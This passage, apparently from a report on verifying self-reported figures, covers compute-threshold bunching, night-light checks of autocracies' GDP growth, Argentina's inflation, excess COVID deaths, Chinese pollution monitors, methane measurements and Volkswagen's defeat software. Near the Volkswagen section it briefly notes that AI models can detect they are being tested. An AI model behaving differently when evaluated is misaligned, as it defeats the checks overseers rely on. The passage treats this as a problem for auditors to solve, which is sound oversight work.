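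Exact compute figures might eventually be enough to detect developers keeping their models just below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. If 200 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, about 30 would be within a factor of two of the threshold. If a similar number were just below it, a test could detect avoidance by half of the developers, but probably not by a quarter.

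The EU's AI Office is best placed to run such a test because it can request exact figures from developers above and below the European threshold.

Even a clear gap would not show that anyone had misreported. Ghanem and Zhang could treat a sharp jump as suspicious because no city controls its air quality precisely, but a developer can control its training compute almost exactly and may lawfully stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or using more compute when the model answers questions. None of the laws it surveys attaches duties to compute used at that later stage. Some developers may also stay below a threshold without trying to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the first, general phase of training now matters less relative to reinforcement learning and the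 compute a model uses while running.

A checker could distinguish avoidance from ordinary engineering choices by looking for a gap that appeared only after a law took effect, and only at the legal threshold, not at other values such as 3 × 10^25. The checker would need the training logs or an independent measurement of the computing power used to distinguish lawful avoidance from false reporting.

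### Results just under a danger threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes. So a developer has a reason to prefer a result just below its own threshold. But a bunching test needs a numerical score and limit, and many of these thresholds describe a dangerous ability in words.

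Where both a score and a limit exist, a checker could pool results from many developers by expressing each score as a distance from its limit. The checker would need at least 23 results close to their limits to detect a shift of one half, and more if the scores are noisy. Each developer must also have set the limit before seeing the score. A gap could still appear even if every published figure is true, because a developer whose model crosses the limit may postpone the release and never publish the result. The checker would therefore also need the results for unreleased models.

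The variance test works poorly on repeated runs of the same evaluation, because an honest developer's scores can look much too smooth. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 tasks, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 20 half of the time. Its average score is 70. If every task had a 70 percent chance of success, the variance between runs would be 21, but it is actually only 5.

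## Comparing growth figures with satellite images of night lights

A government that exaggerates its economic growth by the same proportion every year can pass all the tests described so far, because its figures need not have unusual digit patterns, cluster at a threshold or vary too little. To detect the exaggeration, a checker needs a proxy that the government doesn't control. For gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, economists often use satellite measurements of light at night.

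### How satellites record night light

US Air Force weather satellites have recorded lights on the ground since the 1970s, and the digital archive begins in 1992. The Air Force wanted pictures of moonlit clouds, and the lights of towns were a by-product. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, describe how the images become data. Each satellite passes over every place between 8:30 and 10 p.m. local time. Government scientists discard nights with clouds, bright moonlight, northern lights or forest fires. They then average the remaining nights, about 39 per place in a typical year.

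The result is a grid of cells, each a little under one square kilometer at the equator. Each cell has a whole-number brightness from 0 (no light) to 63 (the brightest value the sensor can record). A country's brightness is the average over all its cells.

Light at night tracks economic output because almost everything people do in the evening requires light, and people use more of it as they get richer. South Korea's economy grew by 119 percent between 1992 and 2008, and its average brightness rose by 72 percent, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7 percent. The town of Ilakaka in Madagascar emitted no visible light in 1998, when people discovered sapphires and rubies nearby, and became steadily brighter over the next five years.

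Brightness is a poor guide to how rich a country is. Bangladesh is brighter on average than Canada, because most of Canada is empty. Henderson and colleagues therefore compare each country with its own past. They also think lights measure long-term growth better than short slumps. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, Indonesia's GDP fell by 13 percent but its brightness fell by only 6 percent, perhaps because street lamps stay in place during a recession.

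### Turning light into a growth estimate

The relationship between light and output is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another. Henderson and colleagues estimated it for 188 countries from 1992 to 2008 with this equation:

ln(GDP) = ψ × ln(lights) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as Canada's empty land. The year effect removes changes that affect all countries, such as a new satellite with a more sensitive sensor. The remaining coefficient, ψ, is the elasticity. It was 0.277, so 1 percent more light goes with about 0.28 percent more GDP. Over the whole period from 1992–93 to 2005–06, the elasticity was slightly higher, at 0.32.

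In the researchers' main estimate for low- and middle-income countries, 1 percent more income produces about 1.15 percent more light. If the satellites measured perfectly and all growth emitted light equally, ψ would be 1/1.15, or 0.87. But brightness also changes for reasons unrelated to growth, and this noise lowers the coefficient to about 0.3. A coefficient of 0.3 therefore does not mean that light grows three times as fast as the economy.

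Lights can also improve a weak official figure. Henderson and colleagues take a weighted average of the two estimates:

combined growth = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from lights

The best weight depends on how large the errors of each estimate usually are. If V stands for the variance of those errors, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

λ = V(lights) / (V(lights) + V(official))

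The researchers used World Bank ratings to divide 113 low- and middle-income countries into 83 with better statistics and 30 with very poor ones. Nobody can observe the errors in official growth directly, so the researchers assumed that 90 percent of the variation in official growth among the 83 was real. Under that assumption, V is about 0.035 for lights and 0.037 for the official figures of the other 30, which gives official growth a weight of 0.48. If only 60 percent of the variation among the 83 were real, the weight would drop to 0.26.

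The table shows average yearly growth from 1992–93 to 2005–06 for five of the 30 countries.

| Country | Official growth | Predicted from lights | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Vietnam | 7.6% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Liberia | 6.8% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Ghana | 4.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Burundi | −0.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The 3.3 percent for Myanmar is the equation's prediction, not a measurement of true growth. Because the elasticity is so low, the predictions stay close to the average for all countries. Myanmar's lights would have had to become about fifteen times as bright in 13 years for the equation to predict the official 10 percent. The comparison will therefore usually make very high official growth look overstated and very low official growth look understated, even when the figures are correct.

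The combined figure is also unsuitable for correcting a dishonest government's reports, because it relies on official errors being random and keeps 48 percent of any deliberate exaggeration. Henderson and colleagues suspected Myanmar's regime of exaggerating its growth but did not test for it.

Researchers disagree about how much night lights add to official statistics. Henderson and colleagues note that Chen and Nordhaus (2011), using a similar method, gave lights less weight than they did. *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013) summarizes Chen and Nordhaus's conclusion that lights improve on official statistics only in countries where those statistics are poor.

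### Do autocracies exaggerate more?

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for deliberate exaggeration by comparing autocracies with democracies. In a democracy, the press, the opposition and the courts can examine official growth figures. If those checks work, autocracies should report more growth than democracies for the same increase in light.

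The reasoning takes three steps. Suppose true growth is proportional to the growth in light:

true growth = β × growth in lights

Suppose also that a government inflates its true growth by a share *m*:

reported growth = (1 + m) × true growth

Putting the two together gives

reported growth = β × (1 + m) × growth in lights

The elasticity is β for an honest government, whose *m* is zero, and 35 percent higher for one that overstates its growth by 35 percent. For example, if 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies, it would go with about 4 percent more in autocracies.

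Martinez used satellite data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, GDP figures from the World Bank and the yearly ratings of political freedom by Freedom House, an American nonprofit. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(GDP) = β × ln(lights) + γ × autocracy + σ × (ln(lights) × autocracy) + country effect + year effect + error

The interaction term multiplies light by autocracy. Its coefficient, σ, measures how much the elasticity rises with each step toward autocracy. The separate autocracy term accounts for any overall tendency of autocracies to have higher or lower GDP than expected from their lights.

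The coefficient σ was 0.022 for each point on Freedom House's seven-point scale. The elasticity is therefore about 0.13 higher in the least free countries than in the freest, which is large compared with the average of around 0.3 for all countries. From such estimates, Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a government that reports 2.7 percent growth when the true rate is 2 percent.

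Small yearly exaggerations add up. After 21 years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year is 52 percent larger, but one growing at 2.7 percent is 75 percent larger. A government that reported the higher rate when the lower one was true would by then be overstating its GDP by about 15 percent. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez explains that only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013 were democracies according to official figures, compared with ten according to the adjusted figures.

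The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), covered 179 countries up to 2008 and found that the most authoritarian regimes inflated growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

### Separating manipulation from other causes

A higher elasticity could have many causes other than lying. For instance, autocracies might grow by building things that emit little light. Martinez therefore tested predictions that should hold if governments manipulate the figures but would be hard to explain otherwise.

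If autocracies exaggerate their growth, the gap between them and democracies should widen when exaggeration is more useful. The draft reports that the gap was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Foreign aid provides a sharper test. The World Bank's International Development Association gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries whose income per person is below a threshold, so their governments have a reason not to look too rich. Among countries that were initially eligible, the gap appeared only after their income had passed the threshold.

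The gap should also be wider where fewer institutions can stop manipulation. Martinez found that it was larger in countries that lacked an elected legislature, a constitutional court or a central bank that controlled monetary policy. It was absent in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing statistics. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the aid threshold, because countries with such institutions differ in many other ways, and a government that manipulates its figures may avoid the stricter standard.

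The most useful test for a checker divides GDP into its components. Some can be checked against other sources, such as trading partners' records for exports and imports, and household surveys for private consumption. The elasticity was no higher in autocracies for these components. It was higher only for investment and government spending, where the statistics rely on the government's own account of what it spent.

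Autocracies could also produce this result without falsifying anything, if they waste more money than democracies. National accounts value most government services at what they cost, so a government that wastes money on an empty airport adds to GDP without adding much light. But there is no obvious reason for waste to begin when a country loses access to aid, or to increase before elections as the incentive to lie does. Together, the tests make manipulation the best explanation for at least part of the gap, though its exact share is uncertain.

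### Objections to the lights method

The sensor cannot record values above 63, so a city center that has reached this value can grow without appearing brighter. This affects only 0.1 percent of cells worldwide and 1.6 percent in the Netherlands. It mostly affects rich, crowded countries, many of them democracies, and makes their GDP growth look too high relative to the growth in their lights. Correcting it should therefore tend to widen the gap that Martinez found.

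Changes of satellite are harder to dismiss. Several satellites collected the data, and the Air Force adjusted their sensors' sensitivity without recording the settings. Aging satellites also drifted into orbits that passed over earlier in the evening. Economists usually rely on year effects to remove the differences between satellites. *Lost in Translation?* (2025), a review of economic research using night lights, argues that this is appropriate only if the differences are random, and cites evidence that they are not. However, the changes would undermine Martinez's conclusion only if they distorted measured growth in lights differently in autocracies and democracies. The draft reports that the result held after allowing for changes of satellite.

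The older images are also blurred, so light from a city spills into neighboring cells. This matters most for small areas, because much of the blur averages out over a whole country. Gibson, Jiang and Zhang, in *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?*, estimated the economic damage from typhoons in Philippine municipalities and got results more than 50 percent larger with the old sensor than with a newer one called VIIRS. VIIRS is the better choice for recent years, but its yearly series starts in 2012, so checkers can't use it to retest most of the period Martinez studied.

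The structure of an economy can also change the elasticity. Henderson and colleagues point out that making more steel emits more light than writing more software. Oil producers burn off unwanted gas in bright flares, which made up about 31 percent of recorded light in sub-Saharan Africa in 2000. When a village is connected to the grid, its brightness may jump long before its income does. If democracies connected more villages than autocracies, they would have more light for the same growth, and autocracies would appear to exaggerate theirs. To address these objections, Martinez let the elasticity vary with the makeup of the economy, urbanization and access to electricity as well as with autocracy, and the gap between autocracies and democracies remained.

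Those controls can only cover differences that somebody has measured. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019) argues that the relationship between light and output differs from country to country because of latitude, habits and other factors, so studies that assume a common relationship find manipulation too often. When Chan, Frey and colleagues allowed each of 132 countries its own elasticity, their estimates of manipulation became markedly smaller.

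This approach is more cautious, but it hides the distortion Martinez was looking for. If a government inflates growth by 35 percent every year, its elasticity will be 35 percent too high, and a method that estimates each country's elasticity from its own reported figures will treat that as the country's normal level. The method can detect only exaggeration that varies from year to year, so the smaller estimates are compatible with steady exaggeration.

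Chan and colleagues also found that governments in democracies became more popular after reported growth exceeded what night lights predicted. An overstatement of 1 percent preceded an increase of about 0.5 percent in the share of people who intended to vote for the government. They interpret this as governments manipulating the figures and winning support as a result. But real growth that the satellites missed, such as a boom in office work, would also please voters, so the evidence of manipulation is weaker for democracies than for autocracies.

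Replication has so far mostly confirmed the study's arithmetic. An automated rerun of its files, titled *Martinez (2022)*, obtained a main coefficient of 0.0216, close to the published 0.022. This makes a coding error unlikely but doesn't help determine whether manipulation caused the gap.

### The dispute over China

Economists have argued for more than two decades about whether China's growth figures are accurate. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reportedly admitted that the country's GDP estimates were unreliable. Martinez's draft lists the main studies on each side. Rawski (2001), Young (2003) and Maddison (2006) argued that the national accounts exaggerated growth. Holz (2006, 2014), Mehrotra and Pääkkönen (2011), Nakamura and colleagues (2016) and Clark and colleagues (2017) found no evidence of manipulation or concluded that official figures may have understated growth.

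The draft supports the first group's view. China's official figures imply that its economy more than tripled from 1992 to 2008. The draft's adjustment for autocracy lowers that to just under two and a half times its original size, which is still among the fastest growth in the world.

But most of this adjustment comes from China's type of government. The model estimates how much autocracies exaggerate growth on average and reduces China's figure accordingly. It would make a similar reduction for an equally autocratic country with honest statisticians. Night lights are also difficult to use for China. *Illuminating the Global South* cites research from China, Indonesia and South Africa in which lights tracked output poorly outside cities between 1992 and 2013.

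The evidence of exaggeration is more direct at lower levels of government. Martinez cites work by Wallace (2016) indicating that provincial officials inflated the growth they reported to Beijing. That doesn't establish that the national figure is too high, because national statisticians may correct for the exaggeration.

### Why lights cannot convict a single country

Henderson and colleagues' results imply that the method reveals little about any one country. In the 30 countries with the poorest statistics, official growth typically differed from the growth predicted from lights by about 2 percentage points a year, even averaged over 13 years. A test with a false positive rate of 5 percent could therefore flag only gaps above about 3.3 points. If a government reported 5.4 percent growth when the true figure was 4 percent, an exaggeration of 35 percent, the test would catch it only about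 one time in six. The gaps would usually be larger for a single year, because the errors would not average out.

Exaggeration is much easier to detect across a group of countries than in a single one. With independent errors of this size, the uncertainty in the average gap falls from 2 points for one country to about 0.3 for 50, so an average exaggeration of 1.4 points would be obvious. But averaging does not reduce errors that the countries share, which is why the disputes over electrification and economic structure matter.

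An extreme gap can still justify a closer look at one country. Myanmar's gap was almost 7 points, more than three times the typical size, although the cause could be poor statistics rather than manipulation.

The method's weakness for single countries also limits how researchers can use corrected GDP figures. Alvarez (2024) repeated earlier studies of economic freedom with Martinez's adjusted data and found that the association between economic freedom and income was 1.1 to 1.62 times as strong as before. The adjusted figures are reasonable for estimating an average relationship like this one, but they are a poor basis for ranking one autocracy against another because the correction does not identify which exaggerated more.

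Checkers can also test a lights-based measure on known cases. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) measures exaggeration by cities and examines the results where local falsification is documented. Its alternative measure ranks the cities each year by reported GDP and by brightness. A city that ranks much higher on GDP than on brightness deserves attention, and this comparison doesn't require estimating the elasticity.

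### What makes a good proxy

A useful proxy has to be hard to fake. Henderson and colleagues found that electricity consumption predicted GDP about as well as lights did, with almost the same elasticity. But electricity data would be a worse check on a dishonest government, because they often come from utilities that the government owns or regulates. Officials could alter those figures far more easily than they could install and power enough lamps to change what a satellite records.

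The checker also needs to calibrate the proxy on reporters with reliable figures. Martinez established the normal relationship between light and growth in democracies, then applied it to autocracies. If the trusted group also exaggerates, the method measures only the difference between the groups. If democracies overstated their growth by 5 percent, a measured gap of 35 percent would mean autocracies overstated theirs by about 42 percent.

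Finally, the checker must know how the proxy relates to the exact figure being checked. A relationship that holds for countries may not hold for cities. Gibson, Kim and Li compared counties in China and the United States with districts in Indonesia and found that the elasticity varied with the size of the area, whether it was urban, the period and the sensor. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) finds an elasticity close to one for small areas in Italy and the United States, but warns against using it for poor, rural or dimly lit places without new calibration. With an elasticity of one, 10 percent more light means 10 percent more output, while the national elasticity of about 0.3 implies about 3 percent. Satellite estimates of data centers have the same problem, because a building is hard to hide but its size is only loosely related to the computing done inside.

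## Comparing a figure with a second measurement of the same thing

A second measurement covers the same quantity as the reported figure, so the two can be compared directly as long as their definitions match. For example, a government might report that food prices rose by 8 percent when an outsider finds that they rose by 20 percent. Checking a figure against a proxy also requires a model that links the two, such as the elasticity between night lights and GDP, and an error in the model becomes an error in the check.

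Many second measurements involve some modeling. Counting the extra deaths in a pandemic requires an estimate of how many people would have died anyway, and an aircraft crew measuring a gas leak needs to know the wind speed. But the checker can test these models without relying on the reported figure.

### How to make the comparison

The checker first matches the scope, dates and units of the two measurements. For example, an outsider who has only supermarket prices should compare them with the food and household part of the official price index and leave out rent and fuel.

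The next step is to measure the gap and decide whether it is larger than the normal error of the two measurements. If their errors are small and independent, then

typical error of the gap = √(error of the first² + error of the second²)

Two honest measurements that are each typically off by 10 percent will differ by about 14 percent, so measurement error alone can explain a gap of that size.

If the gap is larger, the checker looks for innocent causes. The second measurement may cover different places or products, use a slightly different definition, or come from an instrument that reads too high. As with a proxy, it helps to try the method on reporters whose figures are trustworthy. If the results disagree with those figures too, the method is probably at fault.

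### Argentina's supermarket prices

The provincial price indexes that first cast doubt on Argentina's inflation figures came from cities other than Buenos Aires, where the official data came from. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, measured prices in Buenos Aires itself. From October 2007 to March 2011, a program visited supermarket websites in Argentina and four other Latin American countries every day and recorded the price of every product, about 20,000 per store.

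Cavallo grouped the products into categories such as milk and calculated the average price change in each category as a geometric mean. For *n* products with price *p* on day *t*:

category change = (product of all the ratios p(t) / p(t−1))^(1/n)

Multiplying the daily changes together gives an index for each category. Cavallo combined these indexes using the official weights and compared the result with the same parts of the official index.

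The method worked well in the other countries. Average yearly inflation in Chile was 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the official data, and in Venezuela it was 27.43 percent online and 29.38 percent in the official data. In Argentina it was 20.14 percent online and only 8.38 percent in the official data. Over the whole period, Argentina's online prices more than doubled while its official index rose by 35 percent.

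Cavallo then tested several innocent explanations. Prices at a second, online-only store for wealthier customers also rose much faster than the official index, which suggests that the first supermarket was not unusual. The 597 products under price controls became more expensive at a similar rate in the long run, because stores raised their prices quickly once the controls ended. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from official statisticians sampling controlled goods. To rule out a difference in method, Cavallo copied the official basket of basic foods, whose contents are public. Its price rose by 91 percent using online prices and 31 percent in the official figures.

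Online prices are unlikely to have risen enough faster than store prices to explain the difference between the two measurements. Cavallo calculated that if they had, online customers would have been paying over 60 percent more by March 2011 than people shopping in the same chain's stores.

The comparison is strong evidence of manipulation but weaker evidence of how officials did it. An index that rose by one third of the online inflation rate each day closely resembled the official one, so Cavallo suspects that officials altered the final totals. In Aragão and Linsi's account, officials excluded prices that had risen by more than 15 percent, which suggests that they interfered earlier in the calculation. Cavallo, however, could not reproduce the low official figures even by using only the products with the lowest inflation in each subcategory.

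The government's own accounts also gave reason to doubt the consumer price index. The GDP deflator, a broader price measure used to calculate real growth, moved closely with the index from 1994 to 2006 but rose significantly faster after 2007.

### Excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths

A government can miss COVID-19 deaths by testing too few people or by recording another cause, but it is harder to leave a death out of the civil register altogether. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected death registrations from 103 countries and territories. They used the years from 2015 to 2019 to estimate how many people would normally have died in each week or month of 2020, allowing for the season and the long-term trend. Then

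excess deaths = registered deaths − expected deaths

undercount ratio = excess deaths / reported COVID-19 deaths

Accounting for the trend can greatly change an estimate of excess deaths. Monthly deaths in Russia had been falling by about 2,300 each year, so the expected number for 2020 was about 7,000 a month below the five-year average. A checker who used that average would have missed about 100,000 of Russia's 500,000 excess deaths between March 2020 and April 2021.

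The table shows some of their results, which end at different dates between August 2020 and June 2021.

| Country | Reported COVID-19 deaths | Excess deaths | Undercount ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 25,000 | 16,000 | 0.6 |
| United States | 590,000 | 640,000 | 1.1 |
| Russia | 110,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| Egypt | 6,600 | 87,000 | 13 |
| Nicaragua | 140 | 7,000 | 51 |
| Tajikistan | 90 | 9,000 | 100 |

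Excess deaths and COVID-19 deaths are not quite the same quantity. Lockdowns prevented many flu deaths, and Karlinsky and Kobak estimate that this reduced yearly mortality by 3 to 6 percent in some countries. This helps explain why the ratio of excess deaths to reported COVID-19 deaths is below 1 in Belgium, which counted its COVID-19 deaths carefully. Wars and heat waves raise the ratio. Armenia and Azerbaijan fought a war in 2020, so Karlinsky and Kobak subtracted 4,000 deaths from each country's excess.

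Overloaded hospitals could also increase deaths from other causes. Karlinsky and Kobak think this effect was small, because weekly deaths in Belgium doubled during the first wave and reported COVID-19 deaths accounted for nearly all of the increase. Peru provides further evidence. Its ratio of excess deaths to reported COVID-19 deaths fell from 2.7 to 1.0 when the government adopted a broader definition of a COVID-19 death and revised its past figures. Most of the excess deaths had therefore been COVID-19 deaths that the old definition left out.

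A high ratio could mean that a government hid deaths or that it lacked the means to find them. Karlinsky and Kobak argue that the largest ratios strongly suggest deliberate underreporting. Their argument is more convincing for countries whose daily counts were also suspiciously smooth.

Changes in the ratio of excess to reported deaths over time are also hard to interpret. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. For each reported death, there was about one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine in 2023. WHO attributes a large share of the early gap to indirect deaths, such as those from disrupted health care, giving these more weight than Karlinsky and Kobak do. It attributes the later gap largely to underreporting as countries tested less, so a widening gap need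 not mean that governments became more dishonest.

### Air readings before and after automatic monitors

The jumps at China's blue-sky threshold could not show how far cities had understated their pollution. A better estimate became possible when the country built a network of about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations between 2013 and 2015. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported levels of coarse particles (PM10) just before and just after the day on which monitoring became automatic:

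jump = ln(reported PM10 just after) − ln(reported PM10 just before)

Installing an automatic monitor does not change the air, so a city that had reported accurately should show no jump in its figures when it switches. Cities also switched on different days, which makes it unlikely that a national event, such as a cold spell, caused the jumps. Across 654 comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier figures had been about 26 percent too low.

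The weakness of this design is that the two measurements never cover the same day, so the new instrument may show more pollution because it reads higher than the old one or stands in a dirtier place. Running both side by side for a few weeks would have tested this. Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities, which suggests manipulation. More polluted cities had more pollution to hide, while a change of instrument would probably have a similar proportional effect everywhere, unless the poorer cities also had worse equipment to begin with.

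Automatic monitors make readings harder to edit, but they don't rule out collusion with the people who do the monitoring. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a study of pollution control in China, presents evidence that such collusion led to underreporting.

### Methane measured from the air

Oil and gas companies traditionally estimate their methane emissions by multiplying the number of pumps, tanks and other devices by a standard emission rate for each. Aircraft and satellites can measure the gas itself, because methane absorbs particular wavelengths of light. Emissions measured this way are often far higher than those the companies report.

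In *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) used 32 flights over 12 US basins that produce 70 percent of the country's onshore oil and gas. They estimated that the industry emitted 7.9 million metric tons of methane a year in these basins, about five times the 1.6 million tons in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inventory.

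The two figures come from different periods. The flights took place between June and October 2023, and each covered its area for about two hours in daylight, while the EPA figures were for 2020. MacKay and colleagues consider it unlikely that emissions changed enough in three years to explain the gap. They also had to subtract methane from farms, landfills and coal mines, using estimates from earlier studies.

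The area covered matters more here. The EPA attributed another 6.1 million tons to the rest of the onshore industry, which produces only 30 percent of the output, so it may have assigned some emissions to the wrong places. If the 6.1 million tons were right, the national total would be 14.0 million tons instead of the EPA's 7.7 million, and the EPA's national figure would be too low by a factor of 1.8, not five.

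Satellite data also suggest that the estimating method is a large part of the problem. MethaneSAT, a satellite project led by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American advocacy group, measured 45 regions that account for half of the world's onshore production. Overall, measured emissions were 50 percent above the inventories. The largest discrepancy was in the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, where measured emissions were 410 metric tons an hour, compared with 104 in the EPA's inventory, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*. But in basins that mainly produce oil, measured emissions averaged 30 percent below the inventories, which deliberate underreporting would not explain.

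Colorado provides a more direct test of what companies report, because operators there send the state an emissions figure for each facility. *Colorado Ongoing Basin Emissions (COBE) Updated Final Report* (Brown, Moy and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 aerial scans of these facilities with two models. One started with the operators' reports, added any leaks they seemed to omit, and put emissions at 1.47 times the reported total. The other used only measurements and gave between 3.30 and 5.09 times the reported total for the same facilities.

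The models differ mainly in how they treat leaks below 5 kilograms an hour, many of which the aircraft could not detect. The first model takes ordinary emissions from the operators' reports and only adds to them, so it could hardly have shown that operators had reported too much. The second estimates the small leaks from other data. Its highest estimate depends on continuous monitors at five sites, all owned by one operator. Operators knew about the project before the flights began, so some may have repaired leaks first, which would make both estimates too low.

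Neither result shows that operators lied, because operators can't report leaks they don't know about. Capital & Main quotes Hodshire, one of the researchers, as saying that "a traditional inventory only knows how much you tell it."

### What methane measurements show about one operator

A good aerial sensor can trace a plume to a particular site and often to a single piece of equipment. It can show how fast an operator's tank was leaking when the aircraft passed, but not how long the leak lasted. A leak of 100 kilograms an hour releases 2.4 metric tons if the operator repairs it after a day, and 876 tons if it continues all year.

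The measured rate can also be wrong. *Evaluating Development of Empirical Estimates* (2024) compared two aerial methods used on the same days at 14 gas facilities. One method's total was nearly twice the other's, and at six facilities the averages differed by more than a factor of two. An operator that reports half of one aerial estimate may therefore have reported correctly.

A small survey can also be wrong because it will usually miss the rare, very large leaks that make up much of the total. Daniels and Hammerling (2026), in *Sampling variability under extreme skewness*, repeatedly drew samples of 200 measurements from a set of 7,000 for Colorado's main basin. In 95 percent of the samples, the average was between 40 percent too low and 210 percent too high. It was too low in 72 percent of all samples. For an operator with 200 sites, a single flight over all of them would be about as unreliable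 a guide to yearly emissions if leaks vary as much over time as they do between sites. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

Measurements over a whole basin avoid some of these problems but cannot be divided among the companies that work there. The exception is a site with no close neighbors. *Assessing OGMP 2.0-reported asset-level methane emissions using independent atmospheric measurements* (Stavropoulou, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study of such a site in Wyoming, run by Jonah Energy. It compares the company's reported emissions with two sets of aircraft measurements. Jonah Energy commissioned one set, so only the other is fully independent.

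The pilot is part of a United Nations program in which companies also check their own figures. At the highest reporting level, OGMP 2.0 (2026) requires them to reconcile their source-by-source estimates with measurements of whole sites. According to EDF, reported emissions relative to production tend to rise when companies reach this level, because the site surveys find sources they had missed. A reported increase may therefore reflect better measurement rather than higher emissions.

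### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's official emission results were accurate but misleading. American regulators measured nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, in a laboratory while the car ran on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed because their software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the software turned the controls down and the cars polluted far more.

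In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable analyzers to three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the nitrogen oxide limit of 0.07 grams per mile in the laboratory. On the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed near or below the limit on most routes. Its results made a fault in the portable equipment unlikely and showed that a diesel car could keep its emissions low in ordinary driving.

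The gap did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, since hills and hard acceleration can raise any car's emissions. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's regulators then tested repaired cars in a way the software was not designed for, by repeating one part of the standard laboratory schedule many times. Emissions rose as the test went on. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted using the software. It detected tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running.

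Even with honest staff and good instruments, a second laboratory following the standard schedule would have confirmed the official result. A checker therefore also has to measure the same quantity under conditions that the subject doesn't recognize as a test. The same applies to AI models that detect they are being tested. Including a comparison subject, as the engineers did with the BMW, helps show how much of the gap comes from the change in conditions.

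### Access to the evidence

Each of these comparisons depended on evidence that the reporting party could not easily withhold. Argentina's government threatened economists with fines and jail in 2011 for publishing their own inflation estimates, and seven provinces said they would stop publishing theirs. But supermarkets still had to show their prices to customers, so Cavallo could collect them from abroad. The website Inflación Verdadera published the resulting indexes, and later ones based on online prices, until 2018.

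Death registers are a less secure check because governments control them. When Karlinsky and Kobak asked for monthly or weekly figures, China replied that it did not have the data, and India replied that the data were not available. The automatic monitors in China's cities depended on a national government that could impose them on local officials.

Aircraft can measure methane without the site operator's permission because the gas drifts into open air. The equipment is expensive and can fail. MethaneSAT, for example, lost contact with its satellite after about a year. Volkswagen could not prevent road tests because anyone could buy or rent its cars.

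Anyone can pay to use a publicly released AI model and test it. But outsiders can see a developer's training logs, unreleased models and internal incident records only if the developer allows it or a law requires it.

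## Checking how much computing power an AI developer has used

A large AI data center is hard to hide because its chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment covers the roof or the ground around the building. Outsiders can therefore estimate a site's computing capacity without the owner's help. But they can't see what the chips are calculating, so the value of outside evidence depends on exactly what the developer has claimed.

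### Defining the claim

A figure for computing power may describe all the chips a company owns, the capacity of one site, or the training compute of one model. Chips and sites have a speed, measured in operations per second. Training compute is a total number of operations, so a developer can increase it by training for longer on the same chips. A company can also double its chips without training a larger model, by using the new ones to answer customers' questions.

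Even a plain chip count can be wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, so a company that reports 50,000 chips may mean 50,000 processors or 100,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization estimates the size of data centers, adds that Nvidia's data sheets normally give a speed twice that of ordinary use, because it applies to a special mode that most AI work doesn't use.

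Power figures are also ambiguous because they can refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment alone can draw, or to a site's total power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Large sites also open in stages, and companies don't always say how much of the announced capacity is already running.

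### Two formulas for training compute

One way to calculate training compute starts from the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

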